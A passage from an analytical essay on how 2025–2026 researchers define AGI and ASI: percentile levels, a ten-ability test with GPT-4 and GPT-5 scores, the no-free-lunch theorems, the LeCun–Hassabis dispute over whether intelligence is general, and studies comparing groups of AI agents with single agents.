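| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
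| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

The level below these is for systems without AI. Its example of a narrow system is a calculator, and its example of a general system is Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where companies pay crowds of people to do small tasks. Morris and colleagues evidently don't think a general system has to be a single mind.

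"Levels of AGI" ranks a system only against adults who have the relevant skill, so it would compare the system's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a typical adult has the skills for 30 of them. If that adult is exactly average among skilled people at all 30, they reach the 50th percentile on 30 tasks, while a Competent AGI must reach it on most of the 100. It would have to translate like an average translator and program like an average programmer, so its range of skills would be closer to that of a whole town than to that of any one inhabitant.

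The gap would shrink if the test contained only everyday tasks that nearly all adults can do. Morris and colleagues don't specify the tasks or the proportion a system must pass, though they expect that proportion to be very high but below 100%. They suggest a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. They also leave open whether the people a system is compared with may use tools. In their example, drivers already have software that helps them avoid accidents, so there is little point in comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has none.

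*Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, calls this account "purportedly deflationary", meaning that it presents AGI as a convenient common language and avoids deep claims about intelligence. "Purportedly" seems fair, because people can't agree on the tasks without deciding which human activities matter. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a more technical objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, that the scheme grades performance finely but treats generality as all or nothing. They propose five levels of generality instead.

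Percentiles also don't work for tasks that only groups can do. Nobody can build a container ship alone, so there are no skilled adults to rank a machine against. Any system that could build one would count as better than every human, as would an ordinary shipyard if it were a machine.

### Ten abilities from tests of individuals

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, are much more specific about the tasks. They define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as wide-ranging and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which psychologists developed through a century of factor analysis of people's test scores. The model has *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

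A standard version has sixteen broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out six that mainly concern the body and senses, such as smell and touch, and made ten categories from the rest. Each category is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
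| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores only for these two models, from 2023 and 2025, and not for the much more capable models that followed.

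The individual-mind objection is strongest here, because the categories come from tests that people took alone. Factor analysis of the scores can't find an ability that appears only when people work together. It also picks up only differences between people, so it can miss an ability that nearly everyone has to a similar degree, such as learning from a demonstration.

Hendrycks and colleagues say their test does cover social intelligence. It tests empathy as part of common sense, the recognition of facial expressions as part of image captioning, and *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe, as part of reasoning. Theory of mind is worth two points out of 100. These items mostly test whether a system understands people, not whether it can divide up work with them or settle a disagreement. Weidmann and Deming found that social skill improved a team's performance about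 as much as IQ did, so two points seems low.

Forrester, a consultancy, makes collaboration one of its three criteria for AGI. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, it judged in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra was weakest at collaboration, because current models don't negotiate trade-offs or build up shared context over months as a colleague does. This is Forrester's opinion, not a test result, but its criteria show that a capability definition can include cooperation.

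Adding cooperation would also change the score only slightly. If Hendrycks and colleagues added it as an eleventh ability with the same weight as the others, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 52% if it got no points for cooperation, and rise to 61% if it got full marks. So the objection shows that the list is incomplete, but a critic can fix that by adding to it.

The way Hendrycks and colleagues combine the scores makes a bigger difference. In an ordinary average, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that general intelligence should require balance. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would give GPT-5 zero, because it scores zero for memory storage. The paper's measure combines a range of averages that penalise imbalance to different degrees, and gives GPT-5 about 24%. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this.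 They recommend reporting the ten scores as well as the total, because a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that testers who start from a well-tested theory of human abilities still have to choose how to adapt the human tests to machines, weight the abilities and add them up, and that they should disclose these choices. It also criticizes Hendrycks and colleagues for not stating whether a system must do more than answer prompts.

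Their choice of system is just as contentious. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for a workaround that hides a weakness, such as a model looking up facts with a search tool because its own memory is unreliable. They would presumably side with Adams and Aizawa against counting Otto's notebook as part of his memory, whereas Burnell and colleagues would score the system with its tools. Their objection to such workarounds is partly practical. A search engine doesn't store what a user said last week, and a model that rereads everything at each step can't keep doing so in tasks that last weeks. If better external memory solved these problems, only a preference for what is inside the system would remain.

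The list does capture one weakness that critics care about. Those who see culture as continuing correction say that a fixed model can't take part in it, and GPT-5's zero for memory storage reflects nearly the same failing. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a card-sorting test in which the candidate has to work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong", and GPT-5 scored zero on that too. So psychologists who tested people one at a time had the concepts to identify a weakness that matters for life in a group.

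Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly compare AI with an individual educated adult, not with a "superhuman aggregate" of everything that educated people know between them. They describe their subject as human-level AI, not economy-level AI, and they reject profit as a measure because the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. But their educated adult belongs to a particular society. The examples are in English, and one asks who is president of the United States. Their definition is compatible with the causal reading of the objection, on which people owe their abilities to society, but it conflicts with the stronger view that an individual who has learned these things still lacks general intelligence.

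### The standard applied to people

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that AGI already exists. They define general intelligence as enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and take people as the standard for "enough". No person knows everything or is good at every task, so they don't require that of a machine. They also don't require a human-like mind or a body, and on the latter point they mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

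In an article for the University of California, Erika Johnson describes the three tiers of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The top tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any people make. Chen and colleagues say that the best models have reached the first two tiers and that this is enough for general intelligence. Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, quotes their remark that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

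Their conclusion is conditional. As Chen put it, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". They assume that humans do possess it and set aside the view that nobody does, which they consider coherent but too far from most discussion of AI. So they don't refute the objection's third premise, that an isolated mind has no general intelligence for a machine to match. But they make it harder to hold, because a critic who accepts it can no longer say that machines lack something each of us has.

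The weak point is that the same evidence may not support the same conclusion about a person and a machine. If a teenager wins a gold medal in mathematics, we can assume that she remembers what she did yesterday and can find her way home. People's abilities correlate, and some are so common that nobody tests them. Machines needn't follow this pattern, as Legg and Hutter warned when they discussed giving IQ tests to specialised programs. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage. To hold a machine to the same standard as a person, a tester has to check many abilities that we take for granted in people.

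This doesn't prove that such a system lacks general intelligence. Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on IQ tests. He couldn't have held most jobs, but most people would hesitate to say that he had lost his general intelligence. In his case, Chen and colleagues would seem to be right about intelligence, and Todd about employment.

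Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, rejects the whole approach as *functionalism*, which he describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. He says that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but that concluding it does know the law is a further step. He also finds the testing circular, because engineers build language models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person, and Chen and colleagues then treat such text as evidence of thought.

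The circularity is a serious problem when a human reader is the only judge, but much less serious when something else determines success. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. This concedes much of what a capability definition of AGI requires, because such a definition is based on whether the work gets done. Salvaggio describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible, so he is in effect asking for a process definition.

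Salvaggio's better examples are tasks in which the result depends on who does them. A lonely person may feel consoled by a model's words and still become more isolated. A tester who looked only at the text, or at how the user felt that evening, would miss this failure. But this is an argument for a better test of consolation that follows people for months, and a machine could pass or fail such a test. Salvaggio also says that a model's power lies in the language and not in the model. This repeats the argument from origins, and a barrister's power also lies partly in the language.

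In another reply, the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing. Under OpenAI's charter they clearly aren't, because a system could be as generally intelligent as a shop assistant without outperforming people at most paid work. Chen and colleagues regard such economic requirements as a distortion. That is a reasonable view of intelligence, but it means they haven't shown that AGI in the charter's sense has arrived.

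### AGI as one person, ASI as more than an organisation

In a report first published in June 2026 and since revised, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind define AGI as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. They compare artificial superintelligence (ASI) with groups rather than an individual, requiring it to exceed "the performance of large human-expert collectives" on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity.

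They say that a single ASI may be a collective of millions of instances, or copies of a model running at the same time. They don't say this about AGI, but they call it a "system", and nothing in their definition rules out a collective. They explain that they set the bar for ASI so high partly to avoid having to distinguish precisely between individuals and collectives. This is sensible for software, because an engineer can copy a program together with its memory, run the copies in parallel, let them share what they learn and then shut most of them down. It isn't obvious whether those copies are one mind or a million, but a definition based on capability doesn't depend on the answer.

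If 20,000 experts spend ten years on one problem, they put in 200,000 years of work. An ASI should reliably do better in at most about a tenth of the time, or about one year.

By a "collective", Genewein and colleagues mean the best that a large and well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group". Such a group can never do worse than its best member, as real groups often do because they listen to the wrong person or spend too much time in meetings. This sets a suitably high bar for something that is supposed to be far beyond human ability, but no real organisation works this well, so nobody can run the comparison. Testers can give a thousand adults an exam, but they can only guess how a perfectly run research field would perform.

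Comparing a system with groups of people fixes a fault in Morris and colleagues' top level, which required a system to outperform every human at a wide range of tasks. A machine could outperform each person at everything one person can do and still be unable to build a ship, which takes many people. Genewein and colleagues say their ASI resembles that level, except that it outperforms large groups of experts instead of individual experts.

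Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI as a system that would do no better with help from a large group of humans. This would be a direct answer to the critics, because a system would qualify only if human society had nothing left to add. They decided against it partly because it might set the bar far higher, since people could perhaps go on improving the results of very advanced systems. They also worried that readers would conclude that such a system makes people obsolete, when people would still have to direct it towards results they find worthwhile.

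Genewein and colleagues accept both halves of the critics' second premise, that groups produce intelligence and exercise it. They had already accepted that culture and tools make people more capable. By measuring ASI against groups, they also accept that groups do intellectual work that no member could do alone. A critic could reasonably say that DeepMind's researchers now treat the research field, rather than the individual genius, as the highest form of human intelligence.

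These definitions keep the assumption that an individual has a definite level of general intelligence that a machine can match, which contradicts the third premise. They also keep a single scale, borrowed from Legg and Hutter, that applies to a person, a research field and a machine alike.

Critics have more reason to question the single scale. Besides solving problems, a research field decides which problems are worth solving, trains its own successors and settles disputes. In the thought experiment, the experts get one problem and ten years to work on it. A machine could outperform them on that problem without being able to do the field's other work. Genewein and colleagues could reply that choosing problems and training people are also tasks, and that ASI must excel at virtually all tasks. That reply works for training, but less well for deciding what is worthwhile, since they leave that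 to people.

### The individual as a yardstick

| Definition | What is the system? | Which humans? | Who chooses the tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Any number of "systems" | Not specified | Employers and customers |
| Morris and colleagues | Any AI system | Adults with the relevant skill | Future testers |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | An AI judged by its own memory and skills | A well-educated adult | Psychologists, then the authors |
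| Chen and colleagues | Current language models | Individual people | The authors, from how we judge people |
| Genewein and colleagues: AGI | A system of any make-up | The median person | People, broadly |
| Genewein and colleagues: ASI | A system that may be a collective | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts | People, broadly |

None of these definitions requires a single mind. An older proposal by the psychologist Gary Marcus, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues include in a list of AGI definitions, comes closer to requiring one. He wanted a single system to succeed at three or more of five tasks, such as understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines. This would presumably exclude a collection of five unrelated programs, but a network that could work out which of its parts to use for each task would count as a single system.

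Hendrycks and colleagues depend most on the individual, because they took both their standard and their categories from individuals and they distrust help from outside the system. Morris and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Genewein and colleagues (in their definition of AGI) use individuals only to set the required level of performance. OpenAI's charter leaves open whether individuals set even that level.

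One can use a person as a yardstick without believing that intelligence exists in isolation. James Watt rated steam engines in horsepower because his customers knew what a horse could do at a mill. He could do this without thinking that horses and engines worked alike, or that a horse could work without a farmer to feed and harness it. But he had to specify the conditions, because a horse can pull harder for a minute than all day. Anyone who compares a machine with a person likewise has to state the date, the tools, the time allowed and whether the person may ask a colleague.

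"Human level" in these comparisons is also a summary of a population, one that few individuals fit. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten of their faculties can match at least half of the people in the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. If scores follow the usual bell curve and each pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the figure is one in eleven. A machine that is average at everything therefore performs more evenly than nearly everyone it is supposed to resemble.

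The yardstick can easily lead to an error, though it isn't one in itself. If a machine scores above the median lawyer on every legal test, its owners might fairly claim that it can do much of what a lawyer does. They couldn't claim on this evidence that it can replace a court, because the median lawyer can't do that. A court also has opposing sides, a right of appeal and the power to make people accept a verdict.

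## 2025–2026: The dispute over whether any intelligence is general

Every definition of AGI that uses a person as its yardstick assumes that people have a broad ability worth matching. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks this breadth is an illusion. In his view, human beings are specialists who don't notice what they can't do, so the word "general" in "artificial general intelligence" is a mistake. His objection differs from the individual-mind objection. A critic who says that general intelligence belongs to groups still believes it exists, whereas LeCun's objection, if correct, applies equally to a person, a university and a machine.

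### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

People who deny that intelligence can be general often cite the no-free-lunch theorems, as Chollet did in 2017. A small example shows how they work. A forager picks three mushrooms from one patch. A guide tells her whether the first two are safe (0) or poisonous (1), and she has to guess the third. If she follows the *repeater* rule, she guesses that the third mushroom is like the first two when they agree, and guesses "safe" when they differ. If she follows the *contrarian* rule, she always makes the opposite guess.

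| First two labels | Third label | Repeater | Contrarian | Frequency in a patterned world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong | 35% |
| 0, 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right | 5% |
| 0, 1 | 0 | Right | Wrong | 5% |
| 0, 1 | 1 | Wrong | Right | 5% |
| 1, 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong | 5% |
| 1, 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right | 5% |
| 1, 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right | 5% |
| 1, 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong | 35% |

If all eight outcomes are equally likely, each rule is right in four of them. Any other rule would also be right in four, because whichever two labels the forager has seen, the third is 0 in one of the two remaining outcomes and 1 in the other.

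Wolpert (1996) proved a much more general version in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. It covers even *cross-validation*, a standard way to choose between learning methods by checking which does best on data held back from training. Averaged over all possible problems, cross-validation does no better than choosing the method that does worst on that data. In 1997 Wolpert and Macready proved a companion result for optimisation, the search for the best of many options.

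The 1996 result counts only cases the learner hasn't seen, and it depends on how the tester scores mistakes. Wolpert points out that some algorithms have an advantage under other scoring rules, such as a penalty equal to the square of the error. Under this penalty, a forager who answered "one half" would lose 0.25 every time, while one who answered 0 or 1 would lose 0.5 on average.

The last column of the table describes a world where mushrooms from one patch are usually the same kind. There, the repeater is right 80% of the time and the contrarian 20%. The theorem is still true, but as Yudkowsky told Chollet, nobody faces every possible problem.

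Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, argue that nobody has given a good reason to weight all the possibilities equally. With equal weights, each new label is like a fair coin toss that past data cannot help predict, so assuming them amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They do accept the more modest lesson that any procedure that draws conclusions from data alone must have an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some answers over others. But many standard methods also take a second input, a model that the user chooses to suit the problem. The same method can then be used for many problems, although some of its generality comes from the person who chooses the model.

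Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that a bias towards simplicity, which Legg and Hutter built into their weights, suits most of the problems people care about. Almost all random data are impossible to compress. The chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter than a random string could print it is at most about one in 500,000. Real datasets, by contrast, compress very well. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The tables had no spatial structure, yet the networks learned enough from them for the researchers to prove limits on the networks' error on new cases. Language models also assigned higher probabilities to simpler number sequences, even before any training.

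These experiments make it hard to use the theorems against AGI, although they don't show that one network is the best tool for everything, and people tend to collect datasets in which they expect to find a pattern. Goldblum and colleagues also found that a program could choose between learning methods by cross-validation with little penalty, so a person needn't always supply the model.

### LeCun and Hassabis

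In December 2025 LeCun said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the remark and the argument that followed. LeCun gave the example of chess, which he said people play badly because they can't hold enough of the possible sequences of moves in memory. He added that people think of physics and calculus as the height of intellect, but computers mastered those decades ago, and robots still can't do what a cat does.

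Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused *general* intelligence with *universal* intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program given unlimited time and memory. In this sense, he wrote, such an architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

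This is a weak argument for the generality of brains, because it applies equally to a cheap laptop. With unlimited storage, the laptop could also run any program, and nobody calls it intelligent for that reason. Being able to run a program is also different from being able to find the right one. If the eight mushroom outcomes are equally likely, more time and memory won't help the forager, and the only useful data would be the answer itself.

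Hassabis had a better reply to LeCun's chess example, which shows only that people are worse than computers at one task. He thought it more remarkable that people invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. These inventions show how many different tasks people have taken up. But no single person designed the 747, and Hassabis's evidence for the generality of the brain is mostly evidence of what people have achieved together over many generations, which is what the critics of AGI have been saying.

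Hassabis used "general" in another sense a few weeks later. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) quotes him defining AGI at Davos in January as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all". He wanted it to be able to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, and a new genre of art, as Picasso or Mozart did, and to have the physical skill of elite athletes. Marcus shares this definition. By this standard no individual has general intelligence. Einstein, for example, didn't paint like Picasso. Hassabis could answer that all these people had the same kind of brain, and that his definition concerns what that kind of brain can learn to do. A machine that met his standard would still match the best of the whole species rather than any one person.

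Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years* describes a test Hassabis proposed in February. Engineers would train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it came up with general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, describes a version in which the model has knowledge from before 1901 and must come up with the ideas in Einstein's 1905 papers. In both versions, the model starts with everything earlier generations had worked out and has to take the next step. This is a sensible way to separate what an individual adds from what they inherit, though only for one exceptional individual and one subject.

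### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In February 2026 LeCun and three colleagues proposed a replacement for AGI in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that a goal for the field should be feasible and consistent, and that researchers should be able to measure progress towards it. They consider Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system can do well in every computable environment. They call the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because it treats human abilities as general. They think nobody could assess progress towards OpenAI's definition because the list of valuable work keeps growing.

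The charge of inconsistency is largely an objection to the name. A definition that requires the abilities of a well-educated adult would be consistent under another name. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that the name matters when it describes the aim of a whole field, because people who believe humans are general will try to imitate them. This warning is fair for process definitions but has less force against capability definitions.

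Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the best chess player ever. Cheap computer programs easily beat him, so they conclude that he is good only by human standards. But this example concerns how *well* people can do a task, not how *many* tasks they can do. Morris and colleagues had good reason to separate these two scales, because a person could be mediocre by a machine's standards at ten thousand things and still be very general. Echolocation is a better example, because people can hardly do it at all, although they did invent sonar, which works the same way.

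Goldfeder and colleagues also say that people can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible problems. The arithmetic supports this. If ten yes-or-no facts describe each case, there are 1,024 possible cases, and the number of ways to label them all "yes" or "no" has 309 digits. But nearly all of those labellings have no pattern, so a learner could get them right only by memorising them. The same limit applies to anything that learns. If a system had to handle a sizeable fraction of all possible problems to be general, nothing could be general, and the word would be no use for comparing a person with a chess computer.

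Their alternative is *superhuman adaptable intelligence* (SAI). According to the paper's summary, an SAI could learn to do better than people at every important task within human reach, and could also fill gaps in human ability. The formal definition drops "important" and requires a system that can adapt to exceed humans at *any* task humans can do, as well as at useful tasks they can't.

Either version reintroduces generality. An SAI's range would include everything people can do, or everything important, plus more, and it would have to surpass people instead of matching them. That is a much higher standard than Genewein and colleagues' definition of AGI, which uses the median person. The important difference is that an SAI need only be able to *learn* each task. A system that could learn any job within a day, but forgot the previous one each time, might be an SAI without being able to do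 most jobs at any given time.

Much also depends on what counts as "important". Goldfeder and colleagues use "utility" to exclude an endless supply of pointless tasks, but they don't define it, though they suggest that economic value or social agreement might serve. People who define AGI have to make the same choices.

The no-free-lunch theorems are no reason to prefer SAI to AGI either. If they rule out a system that performs well on every possible problem, they also rule out one that learns every possible problem quickly. SAI avoids this objection because useful tasks share structure, and so does AGI, as long as its definition covers the tasks people do rather than everything computable.

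They also make a more practical argument about resources. They say that a system with a fixed amount of energy will do better if it concentrates on a few tasks, and that a single AI is unlikely to beat specialists at both predicting protein structures and folding laundry. How far this is true depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose that each of ten tasks takes 10 units of training, so ten specialists need 100 units. If 8 of the 10 units teach something that every task uses, a single system needs only 8 + (10 × 2) = 28. If the tasks have nothing in common, a single system saves nothing, and if they conflict, training on one can make it worse at another, which researchers call *negative transfer*. Predicting protein structures and folding laundry presumably have little in common, but law, accounting and customer service all require a command of language.

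### Speed of learning or breadth of skill

Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure SAI by how quickly a system picks up new skills. This has an advantage over a list of tasks, which testers have to keep extending and engineers can prepare for. It also captures some of what critics mean when they describe culture as continuing correction. LeCun has long argued along these lines. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) reports that he paraphrased the psychologist Jean Piaget as saying that intelligence is what you do when you don't know. In February, Hassabis listed the inability to keep learning after release among the main faults of current systems, so his disagreement with LeCun is more about what to call the missing ability than about what it is.

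But a tester can't measure speed without deciding how much breadth matters. One system might learn 10 tasks out of 100 in a day each and never learn the other 90, while another learns all 100 in a week each. The first system is seven times as fast on the 10 tasks it can learn. To say which system adapts better, the tester has to decide how much the 90 failures count.

Speed also depends on what a system already knows. Someone who speaks French will learn Spanish faster than someone who speaks only Finnish, though she may be no better at learning languages. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues say is closest to theirs, accounts for prior knowledge and experience. Their own measure, as they state it, is speed alone, so a system that started with broad knowledge would score higher.

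It isn't obvious how to count experience. Hassabis told an audience in New Delhi that the brain learns very efficiently because it doesn't have to take in the whole internet. At the same summit, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, LeCun said that all the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through her eyes in four years. The child learns from vastly less than a language model does if a tester counts words, but from about the same amount if the tester counts bytes.

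Bennett makes adaptation central and still keeps the word "general". He defines an AGI as an artificial scientist, a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist and can plan and carry out useful experiments. He counts both the data and the energy a system needs. He considers one system more adaptable than another if it completes all the tasks the other does and some more, which makes breadth part of adaptability. This comparison doesn't rank two systems that can each do something the other can't.

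LeCun still seems to consider breadth a goal. In the New Delhi speech he called humans "extremely specialised" but also spoke of approaching human-level intelligence "in everything", not only in language, coding or mathematics.

### Specialists who exchange their work

Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building the strongest possible specialists and, where necessary, combining them into larger systems. They draw partly on biology and economics, where competition often rewards those best suited to a niche. Human societies also combine specialists, which connects LeCun's complaint to the individual-mind objection.

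If a village needs ten crafts and each takes three years to learn, a villager with a thirty-year working life who learned all ten would finish her last apprenticeship on the day she retired. Ten specialists who learned one craft each would have 27 years left to work, and by trading they could all have bread, shoes and a roof. The village could then do all ten crafts, though none of its members could do more than one. If "general" describes what someone can do now, it describes the village better than it describes any villager.

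This supports the critics' claim that groups exercise much of human intelligence. It also means that a critic can't easily hold both objections in their strongest forms. If no intelligence is general, then the village's isn't either, and general intelligence can't belong to groups.

The villagers are also less narrow than their jobs. The baker could have become a cobbler if she had been apprenticed to one, and she can hold a conversation, look after a child and find her way home. A child of the Cooper Creek explorers, growing up among the Yandruwandha, would presumably have learned to prepare nardoo like anyone else. Each person could learn a wide range of skills, and a group turns that potential into a wide range of skills that someone in it actually has.

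None of this shows that a single general system is impossible. The no-free-lunch theorems don't favour groups over individuals. If three foragers with different rules vote on the third mushroom, their vote is another rule for guessing from the first two labels, and it is right in four of the eight equally likely outcomes.

The villagers specialise because life is short and people can't copy skills from one mind to another. Engineers can copy software, so a machine can go on using its skills after the equivalent of thirty years of apprenticeships. Machines may have other reasons to specialise, such as negative transfer, where learning one task makes a model worse at another, or the expense of running a very large model for a small job. How much these reasons matter depends on the tasks and on the overhead of coordination. Researchers can measure this by giving the same work to one AI agent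 and to several.

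## 2025–2026: Whether groups of AI agents outperform single models

In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for nanotechnology, proposed a model of AI's future called Comprehensive AI Services. Tomašev and colleagues summarise it as the view that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from coordinating many services, each with a bounded task, than from a single agent. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might develop new services as people wanted them, so the collection could be general even if no single service was.

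The usual reply is that an integrated agent would outcompete the services. To use the services, someone has to divide a project into bounded tasks, describe each one and combine the results. Anything the descriptions leave out is lost. An agent that handled the whole project could notice in the final week that an assumption it made in the first week was wrong. Customers would choose such an agent if it was also easier to manage.

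This disagreement is largely about two drawbacks. Dividing work among agents loses information, but giving it all to one agent may overload that agent. Developers now build groups of agents out of language models, so researchers can measure both effects.

### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler as a precedent for their patchwork hypothesis, in which general capability first appears in a network of agents that delegate tasks to one another. Their reasons are partly economic. The best model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers respond by selling specialized models. Progress then comes from software that sends each task to a suitable agent.

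The agents also need a common way to find and instruct one another. Tomašev and colleagues cite two existing standards, the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, and think such standards may matter as much as the agents' own skills. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will remain sparse and general capability will come late, but if it becomes almost free, the network could grow very fast. A better coordinating program could also suddenly make the existing agents much more capable.

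Tomašev and colleagues also allow a patchwork AGI to include people. If a network hired people for narrow jobs, such as those that require a body, it would still count "in a weaker sense" as long as the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work. This condition is sensible, because almost any network would be generally capable if people could do the difficult parts.

Their example of the financial report is less convincing. None of the four agents could write the report alone, but only because each lacks the others' tools. An engineer could give all the tools to one agent. The example shows how a group could have an ability that its members lack, but it doesn't show that the work requires a group.

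### A proof about specialists

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *Position* that scaling up a single model isn't enough for AGI, and that a system of specialised agents needs exponentially less data to reach the same accuracy.

The proof relies on the *curse of dimensionality*: the number of examples a learner needs grows exponentially with the number of independent quantities in a problem, because the examples must cover all their combinations. Suppose the world's tasks involve ten such quantities overall but fall into five kinds that involve only two each. Ignoring constants, a single model would need about 10¹⁰ examples, or ten billion, to reduce the error to 10%, while five specialists would need about 5² × 10², or 2,500.

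This advantage comes from the assumptions. Liao and colleagues assume that the tasks separate perfectly and, in the main result, that a *router* sends each task to the right specialist with negligible error. When they include routing errors, which increase with the number of specialists, adding specialists beyond some point makes the system worse. More importantly, they let the specialists exploit the fact that each kind of task involves only two quantities, but assume the single model has to learn as if all ten could vary freely. A large neural network may well learn the simpler structure on its own.

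A second argument is that a single model must compromise between tasks. If one task needs a setting of +1 and another needs −1, a model with a single setting does best at 0, which is wrong for both. But a model with two settings can satisfy both tasks, and large models have billions. Liao and colleagues also require AGI to perform optimally across a nearly infinite range of tasks. A model that compromised a little on every task could miss that standard and still outperform the median person.

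They acknowledge that their theory of routing also covers *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a single model sends each input to specialised parts of its own network. So even if the proof is right, it supports specialisation, which a single model can have internally, and doesn't show that engineers should build several agents.

### The same tasks for one agent and for several

Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave each task to a single agent and to four kinds of group. In the first kind, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers together. In the second, a coordinator directed the agents. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined some coordination with some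 debate. The table shows the average success rates. Some of the lowest figures were calculated from rounded percentages.

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Command-line computing | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
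| Crafting items in a Minecraft game | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Using a group of agents clearly helped in financial analysis, which is close to the example that Tomašev and colleagues chose. One agent looked at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to go through the sources one by one and didn't examine any of them deeply enough. Every agent had the same tools, so tools can't explain the group's advantage.

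In crafting tasks, by contrast, a single agent did better than a group. To make a stone wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. The group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages used up computation that the agents needed for thinking.

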